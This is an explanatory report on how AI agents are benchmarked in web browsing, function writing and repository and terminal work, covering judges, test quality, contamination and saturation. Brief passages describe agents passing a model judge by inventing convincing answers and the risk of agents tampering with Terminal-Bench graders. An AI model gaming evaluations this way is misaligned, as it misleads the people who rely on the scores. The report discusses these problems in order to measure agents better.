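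Xue and colleagues give three reasons why WebVoyager was easy. First, its range of tasks is narrow. They cover only 15 sites, and a language model generated most of them from a small set of examples. Second, many tasks have shortcuts. An agent the researchers built that could only search Google, open a result and look for the answer there solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On a sample from Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22%, including about half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. Third, WebVoyager's judging model reads the agent's final answer, so an agent that invents a convincing answer can pass. Browser Use's published score relied on this judging method.

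Harder tasks and stricter grading both contributed to the 59-point drop for Browser Use, so I would not read it as the size of the error in its earlier score. Xue and colleagues also started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google. This was a reasonable way to test navigation, but it removed a shortcut that a real user would be happy for the agent to take.

The strongest agents were already good at short errands. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%. The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Mistakes with filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, made up 57.7% of Operator's errors.

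Because human grading is slow, the researchers also built WebJudge, which uses a model to grade runs. The model lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, keeps the important ones, and then decides whether the run met the requirements. WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, its verdicts matched those of human graders on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

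Agreement rates like this overstate how good a judge is when most runs fail. Agent-E failed 72% of its tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people 72% of the time. WebVoyager's judging method, using GPT-4o, agreed with people on 75.3% of Agent-E's runs, which is barely better. WebJudge, using the same model, agreed on 86.0%. Agreement also depends on the benchmark. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study, BrowserArena, in which GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time.

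### Sites that change and tasks that disappear

Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks less than two years after publication and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated recorded route. Another check, also cited in *WebForge*, found that 12% of a sample had expired within a year. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 47% includes tasks with outdated routes, which may still be possible.

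Bot-blocking also limits which live sites researchers can use. He and colleagues left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA, and Xue and colleagues removed tasks on sites with strong bot protection. For one of the benchmarks in their study, Lù and colleagues had to replace the default search engine because it blocked automated browsers, which made the tasks impossible. These decisions are sensible if the aim is to compare agents, but they mean that a live benchmark measures success on sites that agents can access, and a customer's errands may involve other sites.

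Maintainers can replace tasks that no longer work, and Xue and colleagues promise to do so with tasks of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years then come from somewhat different tests. Developers who don't want to wait for replacements delete the tasks they consider impossible and report a score on the rest.

*WEBSIGHT* shows how comparisons between agents' scores can go wrong. Bhathal and Gupta report that their agent succeeded on 68.0% of WebVoyager, ahead of 67.0% for Runner H and 61.0% for Operator. Their agent attempted 50 tasks from a filtered set prepared by Skyvern, a company that makes a competing agent. The comparison table mixes results on the full benchmark with results on filtered versions. On 50 tasks, the one-point lead over Runner H equals half a task, and the standard error of the agent's score is more than six points.

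The Operator comparison is worse. The 61.0% matches the result Xue and colleagues obtained on Online-Mind2Web and is far below the WebVoyager score of almost 90%. It seems that the table compares two agents on different benchmarks, and the ranking would reverse if it used Operator's WebVoyager score.

### Generated replicas

Replicas don't change over time as live websites do, but they take a lot of work to build. *WebForge* notes that they also usually lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, and argues that they therefore overstate how robust agents are. This is plausible, since Xue and colleagues found that unexpected pop-ups were one reason failed runs on live sites lasted so long.

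In 2026, several projects tried to reduce the work of building replicas by having models write them. *WebAnything* (2026), which builds local versions of specified websites, reports that WebArena-Infinity alternates between generating a site and testing it. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a replica look like the original by capturing the structure, styling and logos of real pages, rebuilding the site around a small local database, and filling it mostly with real records from sources such as ESPN and OpenStreetMap. This can produce many more sites than people could build by hand, but someone still has to add the delays and interruptions.

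Generated sites also let their designers record everything that happens inside them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent, with human review, to build ten sites and 1,800 tasks for a benchmark called WebStep. Each site runs on a formal model of its possible states and actions. The agent being tested sees an ordinary web page, while the software records events such as "opened this item" or "applied this filter".

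One WebStep task is to find a message from Finley Clark and react to it with a fire emoji. An agent called Fara never found the message. Another, GUI-Owl, found it but chose the wrong emoji. A grader that checked only the final state would give both agents zero, although a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

To separate these failures, Chung and colleagues measure how often an agent finds the right item, and how often it completes the task once it has found it. Multiplying the two gives approximately the overall success rate:

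| Agent | Finds the item | Completes the task after finding it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

The three small agents have similar success rates, but UI-TARS is better at finding items and GUI-Owl is better at finishing tasks. Search is the bigger problem for all three, which fail to find the right item about half the time. Search is hard partly by design, because many tasks include decoys that look identical to the target in a list and differ only in details shown on their own pages, such as the seller.

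Grading intermediate states is harder on sites without such a model, because someone has to decide which states matter, but it can still improve the grading. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks in which scoring a list of checkpoints agreed with human graders more closely than judging the whole run at once.

### Scores in late 2026

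*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), published in November, introduces a successor to WebArena. It has 300 tasks, 79 of which require the agent to use audio or video. The tasks run on 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, and software resets each application before every task.

GPT 6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code tied for first place with 62.3% among the 13 combinations of model and harness tested. Kimi 3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, scored 60.7% in the OpenCode harness, a difference of five tasks that is well within the margin of error. The harness may account for much of the difference further down the table, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.0% in OpenCode and 30.3% in a simpler harness with different tools for audio and video.

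The 62.3% on WebArena-Pro is not comparable with GPT-4's 14.41% on the original WebArena or the 85.3% on WebStep, because WebArena-Pro includes only tasks that a language-model agent failed on its first attempt. This filter keeps the benchmark difficult, but it also makes the score a poor estimate of how often an agent would succeed on a typical mix of errands, many of which would be easy.

The grading is meant to combine the strengths of rules and judging models. Each task has several written criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. If a criterion has one unambiguous answer, it is graded by a rule. Otherwise the software first checks the site's data or the agent's answer, then looks for patterns in the pages visited and actions taken, and finally uses a judging model. Passing any of these checks is enough. This should pass many of the correct runs that WebArena's rules would have failed,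 but it also gives a bad run up to three chances to pass a criterion.

Tasks that involve more than one application remain harder. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 65.7% of tasks within a single application and 55.2% of tasks that crossed applications, such as summarising a support ticket on a new Notion page. GPT 6.1 Sol completed 67.2% and 52.1%, respectively. Tasks that require sound were harder still. Opus 5.5 completed three of 20, even with a tool that transcribed the audio.

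## HumanEval: short functions checked by unit tests

Code is easier to grade than a web task because the grader can run it. The original HumanEval has one turn and no environment, so the model gets no feedback on whether its function works. Agent developers added a feedback loop that lets the model try again. Their scores rose above 90%, and a later study tested how much of the increase came from reasoning and how much from repeated attempts.

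### One problem and its tests

One of the 164 problems is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The description includes three examples, including [5, 8, 7, 1], for which the answer is 12. Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions. A single line of Python is enough to solve the problem.

The function passes only if it gives the right result on every hidden test. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the code with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same thing. When they tried BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity, right and wrong solutions often had similar scores. They wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contained solutions to many published exercises.

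Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. Codex's success rate varied widely by problem. It was 90% for adding one to every number in a list, 17% for the odd-number problem, and 0.5% for decoding a string after another function had rotated each group of three characters.

A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one try at each. When it wrote 100 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them. The same paper introduced the pass@k estimator for scores of this kind. A programmer without the hidden tests would still have to choose one of the 100 solutions, and choosing the one the model rated most probable gave a score of only 44.5%. A better way of choosing could add at most the remaining 33 points, and coding agents try to choose better by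 running tests they are allowed to see.

### A loop of code, tests and notes

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built one of the best-known agents of this kind. For a programming problem, it works as follows:

1. The model writes some tests based on the description. The software discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six.
2. The model writes the function, and the software runs it on these tests.
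3. If the function passes them all, the agent submits it for grading on the hidden tests.
4. If it fails any, the model reads the results and writes a short note about what went wrong.
5. The model rewrites the function with the old code, the test results and the note in its prompt, and the software runs the tests again.

Suppose the first draft for the odd-number problem counts positions from one. Given [5, 8, 7, 1], it returns 1 instead of 12, so it fails a test based on the example in the description. The model might then write that positions start at zero and correct the function.

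With this loop, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. Shinn and colleagues report both figures as pass@1, since the agent submits one function and never sees the hidden tests. Using pass@1 for both is defensible, but the 80.1% is for first drafts and the 91.0% is for functions submitted after several drafts.

The loop depends on the quality of the tests the model writes. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. About 16% of the MBPP functions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Even on HumanEval, 40% of the functions that failed the agent's tests were correct, so the agent could use its next turn to change code that already worked.

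Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, replaced the single series of drafts with a tree. Their agent, LATS, writes five alternative functions at a time and runs each on four tests that the model has written. It then decides which draft to develop further by calculating, for each draft $s$ with parent $p$,

$$\text{UCT}(s)=V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

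Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the draft, based on the model's own rating and the share of tests passed, $N$ counts how often the search has visited a draft, and $w$ is a weight. The first term favours drafts with high estimated value, and the second favours drafts the search has visited less often. LATS repeats this for up to eight rounds, which allows 40 drafts per problem, and submits the one with the highest value. It scored 92.7% with GPT-4. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it scored 83.8%, compared with 68.1% for Reflexion.

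Both teams also tried their agents in WebShop. Reflexion showed no sign of improvement after four rounds on 100 shopping requests, and its notes were unhelpful, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment. LATS, using GPT-3.5, raised the success rate from 28% for a plain ReAct agent to 38%. But LATS had up to 30 tries at each request and received the shop's reward after each purchase, which a real shopper can't do. A ReAct agent with 30 tries reached 32%, so on the 50 requests in the test, the search produced about three more correct orders than repeated attempts did.

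### Trying again without reflecting

The HumanEval results seemed to be evidence that agents program better when they reflect and plan. But Reflexion and LATS also had more tries than the plain model, and their developers hadn't compared them with a model that simply tried again when its code failed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this comparison with three simple baselines:

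- **Retry** runs the model's function on the examples in the problem description. If it fails, the model starts again from the same prompt, up to five tries in all.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

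None of them gives the model feedback on what went wrong. Retry can work even at temperature zero, because GPT-4 doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

The researchers ran each agent five times with the April 2024 version of GPT-4. They repeated the experiment with the June 2023 version, in case the newer model had seen more of the problems in training. The table gives average accuracy and the cost of attempting all 164 problems. The LDB agent debugs a function by following its execution step by step.

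| Agent | Accuracy, April 2024 GPT-4 | Cost | Accuracy, June 2023 GPT-4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 87.6% | $0.42 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |

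Warming did as well as LDB, the best of the complex agents, for less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. Reflexion was no more accurate than a single try by GPT-4. With the older GPT-4 model, Reflexion's best run (82.3%) scored below the worst run of GPT-4 alone (84.8%). With the newer model, the difference was within the variation between runs.

This is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gain in the original paper, but the choice of baseline explains part of the difference. Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with a GPT-4 score of 80.1%, while Kapoor and colleagues measured 86.5% with the June 2023 version. The LDB paper reported only 75.0% for GPT-4. The scores come from different prompts and possibly different versions of the model, but a low baseline makes any agent compared with it look better.

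Kapoor and colleagues also found errors in how developers ran the benchmark. The original HumanEval has no example tests for three problems, and Reflexion's developers left these problems out without reporting it. LATS's developers left out four problems and ran only some of the hidden tests for some of the others. Skipping those tests added about three points to their score, which was 94.4% at the time. One version of LDB had a published score of 95.1% using code attributed to GPT-3.5 that actually came from GPT-4. It scored 88.9% when the researchers reran it with GPT-3.5 as the debugger. They blame many of these discrepancies on the lack of a standard way to run agents on HumanEval, which its designers intended for single answers.

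The experiment makes it hard to attribute the gains on HumanEval to reasoning. An agent that scores higher than it would with a single try may have benefited only from extra tries and a way to recognise a good one. To show that reflection helps, researchers need to compare the agent with one that has the same tests and number of tries but writes no notes.

Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of notes and tests separately on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one try. Adding tests and retries without notes left the score at 60%, and adding the notes raised it to 68%. Notes without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was right and kept changing it. This is some evidence that reflection helps on harder problems, but the gain is only four problems.

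*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) reports similar evidence from exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy was 78.6% at first, 82.7% after a plain retry, and 87.6% when it also had a written explanation of its mistake. Kapoor and colleagues leave open the possibility that reflection helps with harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

Their own comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes either. Reflexion and LATS write some of their own tests, which can be wrong, whereas the simple baselines use the examples in the problem description. The complex agents may have lost because of poor tests rather than because reflection is useless. Plain retries would still be the better choice for problems like these.

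*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) still cites Reflexion's original score of 91%, but notes that the result is for isolated problems.

### Wrong code that passes

A function with a serious error can pass a small set of tests. Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them into a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. On the short lists in HumanEval's tests, the results happened to be in the right order, so the function passed.

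*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding such errors. For each problem, ChatGPT reads a correct solution and suggests about 30 difficult inputs. A program then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list, to create up to a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the model's function and the correct solution on every input and fails the function if any result differs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

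GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+. The difference is 20 problems, so about one in seven of its functions that had passed the original tests was wrong. The rankings also changed. On HumanEval, ChatGPT tied with one open model, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, at 73.2% and was slightly ahead of another, Phind-CodeLlama, at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT scored 63.4%, behind WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 64.6% and Phind-CodeLlama at 67.1%.

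Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected a small set, averaging 16 tests per problem, that still caught the errors other models had made. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this set. The original tests were inadequate mainly because they left out awkward cases.

The researchers also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One is supposed to check whether a date is valid, but it rejects December 31, 1999 because a pair of brackets is missing. The original tests hadn't caught this either.

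The scores for Reflexion, LATS and the simple baselines all come from the original hidden tests. Some of the solutions that passed are probably wrong too, and the published figures don't show whether the extended tests would affect every agent equally.

### Saturation and memory

The better tests in HumanEval+ made the benchmark harder only for a while. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists February 2025 HumanEval+ scores of 95.1% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 94.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of about one problem. At this level, a few ambiguous problem descriptions could affect the ranking as much as any difference in programming ability.

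Models may also have been trained on the answers. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems so that none would be in Codex's training data, but they then published the problems and solutions on GitHub, which later models train on. Most solutions are only a few lines long, so a model can easily memorise them. Developers can also train a model on exercises so similar that a high score is weak evidence of how well it writes other kinds of code.

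*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this by comparing models' scores on HumanEval+ with their scores on easy programming-contest problems. Most commercial models did about equally well on both, but many open models with additional training did much better on HumanEval+. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the contest problems. Contest problems are longer and more varied, so difficulty may explain part of the gap, but it wouldn't alone explain why the gap was much larger for many of the open models. Jain and colleagues suspect that those models' training data was too narrow.

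### Contest problems with dates

Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to replace tests like HumanEval. It takes problems from contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so researchers can limit a model's evaluation to problems published after its training data ends. By May 2024, LiveCodeBench had 511 problems from the previous twelve months, with an average of 17 tests each.

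The dates also help to detect memorised answers. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's results on LeetCode also dropped for problems published after its training data ended. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, which suggests that the later problems were not simply harder. The effect was mostly limited to LeetCode, with fairly stable results on AtCoder, so some models had probably trained on LeetCode problems in particular. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so the size of any monthly drop is uncertain.

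LiveCodeBench's self-repair test is a short version of the coding loop. A model whose program fails receives the error message or the failed test and gets one chance to fix the program. On medium problems, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 24.5% to 36.9%, but Gemini Pro's only from 8.5% to 9.4%. Models differ in how well they use feedback, which a single-answer score can't measure. Even so, the rankings for writing and repairing code were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98 across models. The feedback came from the hidden tests, so the task is easier than debugging without access to those tests.

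Dating the problems reduces the risk of memorised answers, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at contest problems. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on new models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, with 90.52% as of September 1, 2026. It has archived the test because scores have saturated. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Leaderboard* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max first, with 93.5%. The two sites may have used different sets of problems, so the three-point difference isn't a reliable comparison of the models. Much as with HumanEval, the best models now solve nearly all the problems, and small differences in score mean little.

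### What a HumanEval score can still show

HumanEval is still useful for checking small or partly trained models. It is quick, and Kapoor and colleagues paid only five cents to run GPT-3.5 on the whole set. A low score is a useful warning, since a model that can't write a ten-line function from a clear description is unlikely to repair a large program. The 2023 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored from 2.4% to 88.4%, and differences that large are informative even with weak tests. HumanEval+ is better for such comparisons because it catches more wrong code.

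A high score is much weaker evidence about long tasks. In HumanEval, the description contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to find the right file or understand someone else's code. A bad draft does no damage because the agent can throw it away and start again within seconds, which is why plain retries work so well. In a job that takes hours, starting again means losing a lot of work, and there may be no ready-made examples to check whether an attempt has worked.

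HumanEval also can't show whether an agent learns from one problem to the next. As *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* points out, Reflexion discards its notes when a problem ends, so it can repeat a mistake it has just corrected. This doesn't matter when the next problem is an unrelated function, but it would matter in a software project where the same mistake can come up every day.

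## SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench: repository and command-line work

Most programming starts with a large body of existing code, unlike a HumanEval problem, which starts with an empty function. SWE-bench and its successors test work on existing code, using changes that people made to real projects. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a whole computer to work on.

### How a merged change becomes a task

On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer can propose a solution in a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.

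The researchers separated each pull request's new tests from the rest of the change, called the reference patch. They ran the tests on the old code, applied the patch and ran them again. A pull request became a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. These fail-to-pass tests check whether an agent has resolved the issue. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check whether the agent has broken something else. This process produced 2,294 tasks.

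The agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the tests or the reference patch. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and the reference patch edits 33 lines.

### One task from issue to grade

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed when given "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the function had used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

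An agent might first open the file that the user's example imports `kernS` from. It could run the example to reproduce the crash, work out why this input skips the line that sets `kern`, edit the function and run the example again. When the agent stops, its changes to the repository become its patch.

The grader applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. The fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS` returns the formula 2x/(x−1). A patch fails if it prevents the crash but returns a different formula, or if it breaks a pass-to-pass test. Any other patch passes, even if it looks nothing like the reference patch.

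The hidden test uses the same input as the issue, so an agent that runs the user's example can check most of its work before submitting. Other tasks are less fair, and some hidden tests require details missing from the issue.

### When models couldn't look around

The first SWE-bench results came from models that each wrote a patch in one go, not from agents. A keyword search chose some files from the repository, and the researchers put them in the prompt. Claude 2 had the best score, 1.96%.

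Finding the right code was a large part of the problem. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of retrieved files, the search missed every file in the reference patch on almost half of the tasks. Raising the limit made the search more likely to include the right files but lowered Claude 2's score, from 1.96% at 13,000 tokens to 1.22% at 50,000. The model apparently couldn't pick out the relevant code from everything else.

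Giving Claude 2 exactly the files that the reference patch edited raised its score to 4.8%. Showing it only the code around the edits in those files raised the score to 5.9%, so it still failed about 94% of the tasks when shown almost exactly where to make the change. An agent can search again after a bad result and run the code after a bad edit. By August 2024, the best agents were resolving 20% of the full SWE-bench benchmark.

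### What SWE-bench Verified contains

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. About 540 tasks remained. The final 500 include as many of the longer tasks as possible.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose on tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

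The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared these estimates with the size of the reference patches:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
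| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | – |

About nine in ten tasks should therefore take less than an hour. The estimates may be too low, because when METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain point out that this sample is tiny and that the engineers may not have known the code. Even if every estimate were several times too low, most tasks would still take less than a working day.

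The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Bug fixes make up 87% of them, feature requests 9% and restructuring of existing code 4%. Almost half come from one project, the web framework Django, and the five largest projects account for more than 80%. An agent that improved by ten points on the Django tasks alone would gain almost five points overall.

Brand and Denain say the tasks are small partly because of how researchers selected them. Pull requests that come with their own tests tend to fix isolated bugs, and the screening then removed vague issues that might have been solvable with more context. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent can navigate a Python project and fix a small, well-described problem.

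Some issues suggest a fix. Other researchers have called this a leak of the solution, but Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include suggestions and many projects ask for them. These suggestions are realistic, but they mean the user has already done some of the diagnosis, so success on these tasks is weaker evidence that the agent could have done it alone.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and evidence that models had seen the solutions in training. Other developers continued to report scores. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026.

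### Larger changes in SWE-bench Pro

Deng and Da built SWE-bench Pro partly because 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. They excluded such small edits, and Pro's reference patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. No project contributes more than 100 of Pro's 1,865 tasks, while Django dominates Verified.

The tasks fall into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Another 858, from 12 other projects, remain private so that researchers can later check whether developers have tuned their agents to the public set. The last 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups.

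Deng and Da took the tasks from pairs of consecutive versions of a project's code. The original descriptions often had too little detail to use. One developer had written only that a change enabled importing contacts in vCard 4.0 format. For the benchmark, people expanded this into a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour.

The agent also gets a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of functions and classes. One task is to make Open Library, a book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. The requirements specify which files to change, when to use Google Books, and that the agent must skip a book if the search returns more than one match. The agent still has to write the code and make it work with the rest of the system, but people have already made many of the design decisions.

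Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and Da attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names. Such tests probably explain much of the drop, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build and where. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so it can't show how well the agents would have done on the vaguer tasks under a fair grader.

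On the public tasks, frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of this increase may come from larger budgets. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score in Deng and Da's paper, at medium reasoning effort and with a $2 cost limit. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% with the limit and 42.7% without it. The best score without the limit was 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

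OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Scores on the start-ups' code were lower. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort resolved 15.7% of those tasks, compared with 25.9% of the public ones with the cost limit and 41.8% without it. Deng and Da don't specify whether the limit applied to the start-up runs, so the gap could be anywhere from 10 to 26 points. The gap may be due to unfamiliar code, harder tasks or both.

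### A whole computer in Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench, the agent types commands in a container, where it can install packages, start programs, write its own tools and change system settings. Because the tests check the result rather than a patch, the tasks can cover much more than repairing code. In Terminal-Bench 3.0, agents submit files such as database snapshots, trained machine-learning models, mathematical proofs, music scores and designs for mechanical parts.

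In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tests checked the final state of the container. Version 3.0 copies the agent's output into a second container and runs the tests there. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grader and lets the developers regrade old attempts after they correct a test. Before accepting a task, they also run an agent that tries to cheat.

*TerminalWorld* (2026), a similar benchmark with 1,530 tasks, describes two simple checks for test suites. The reference solution must pass every test, which catches tests that nobody could pass. An untouched container must fail every test, which catches tests that an agent could pass by doing nothing. *TerminalWorld* also compares its tasks with 241 from Terminal-Bench and finds that the Terminal-Bench tasks include too little of some common work, such as managing groups of containers and automating the testing and release of software.

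Terminal-Bench has changed often since its launch in May 2025. By June, Warp's agent had resolved 52% of the tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. Merrill and Shaw (2025) replaced the set that November with 89 harder tasks. They had also found problems in the old tasks, including a YouTube download that could work one day and fail the next because the site kept changing its defences against bots. Version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks.

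The best agents now complete most Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% as of October 1. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 85.02%, while Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. The order of the leading models therefore depends on who runs the test and how.

Version 3.0 was much harder. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on the 74 new tasks, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4%. The new version also separated models more clearly, widening Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 from 4.9 points to 12.7.

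Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because the latest models solved them every time. It also repaired 19 others and gave the agent eight hours for every task. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, the release added no tasks, leaving 66. Scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 still aren't comparable, because an agent may now pass a task it would have failed before because it ran out of time or the test was faulty.

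### How the three compare

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | Depends on the harness | Up to 50 in Deng and Da's runs | The chart for version 3.0 extends to 1,250 |
| Time | 91% of tasks under an hour for an engineer (estimated) | Hours to days for an engineer (estimated) | Up to eight hours for the agent in version 4.0 |
| Freedom of approach | Any code change that passes the tests | Any code change that meets the requirements and uses the given names | Any commands or programs that produce the right result |
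| What the agent is told | The original issue | A rewritten issue, requirements and often function names | The instruction and, since version 3.0, the time limit |

Deng and Da's "hours to days" is a description of what the tasks may require, and they don't report timing anyone.

Step counts also depend on the agent. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Fable 5 used more tokens and took fewer actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, although their success rates were almost the same.

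Token counts show how much longer the attempts have become. Vals AI reports that Opus 5.5 used about 270,000 tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and took just over six minutes on average. Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on version 4.0, or about 20 million per attempt if it made the usual five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. Vals AI and the leaderboard may count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 70-fold difference. In June 2026, *SWE-Marathon* described existing agent benchmarks as mostly short. Its own average of 27.2 million tokens now looks less unusual beside the estimate for version 4.0.

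### What each adds to writing a function

SWE-bench also requires an agent to search unfamiliar code and avoid breaking what already works. The benchmark only partly checks for breakage. Brand and Denain note that the grader runs only the tests in files that the original pull request changed, so an agent can break code elsewhere in the project and still pass.

SWE-bench Pro requires more changes that have to fit together. In Deng and Da's results, success rates fell sharply as the number of files increased. They also had GPT-5 read the end of each failed run and classify the failure. Of the 533 failures it classified for Claude Sonnet 4, the model ran out of room for its history in 171 and got stuck in a loop in 101. These failures of sustained work can't occur in HumanEval, which asks for a single answer. Opus 4.1, by contrast, submitted a patch in about three-quarters of its failed runs,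 and the most common problem was that the patch did the wrong thing. A low score on long tasks can therefore come from ordinary programming mistakes as well as from failing to sustain the work.

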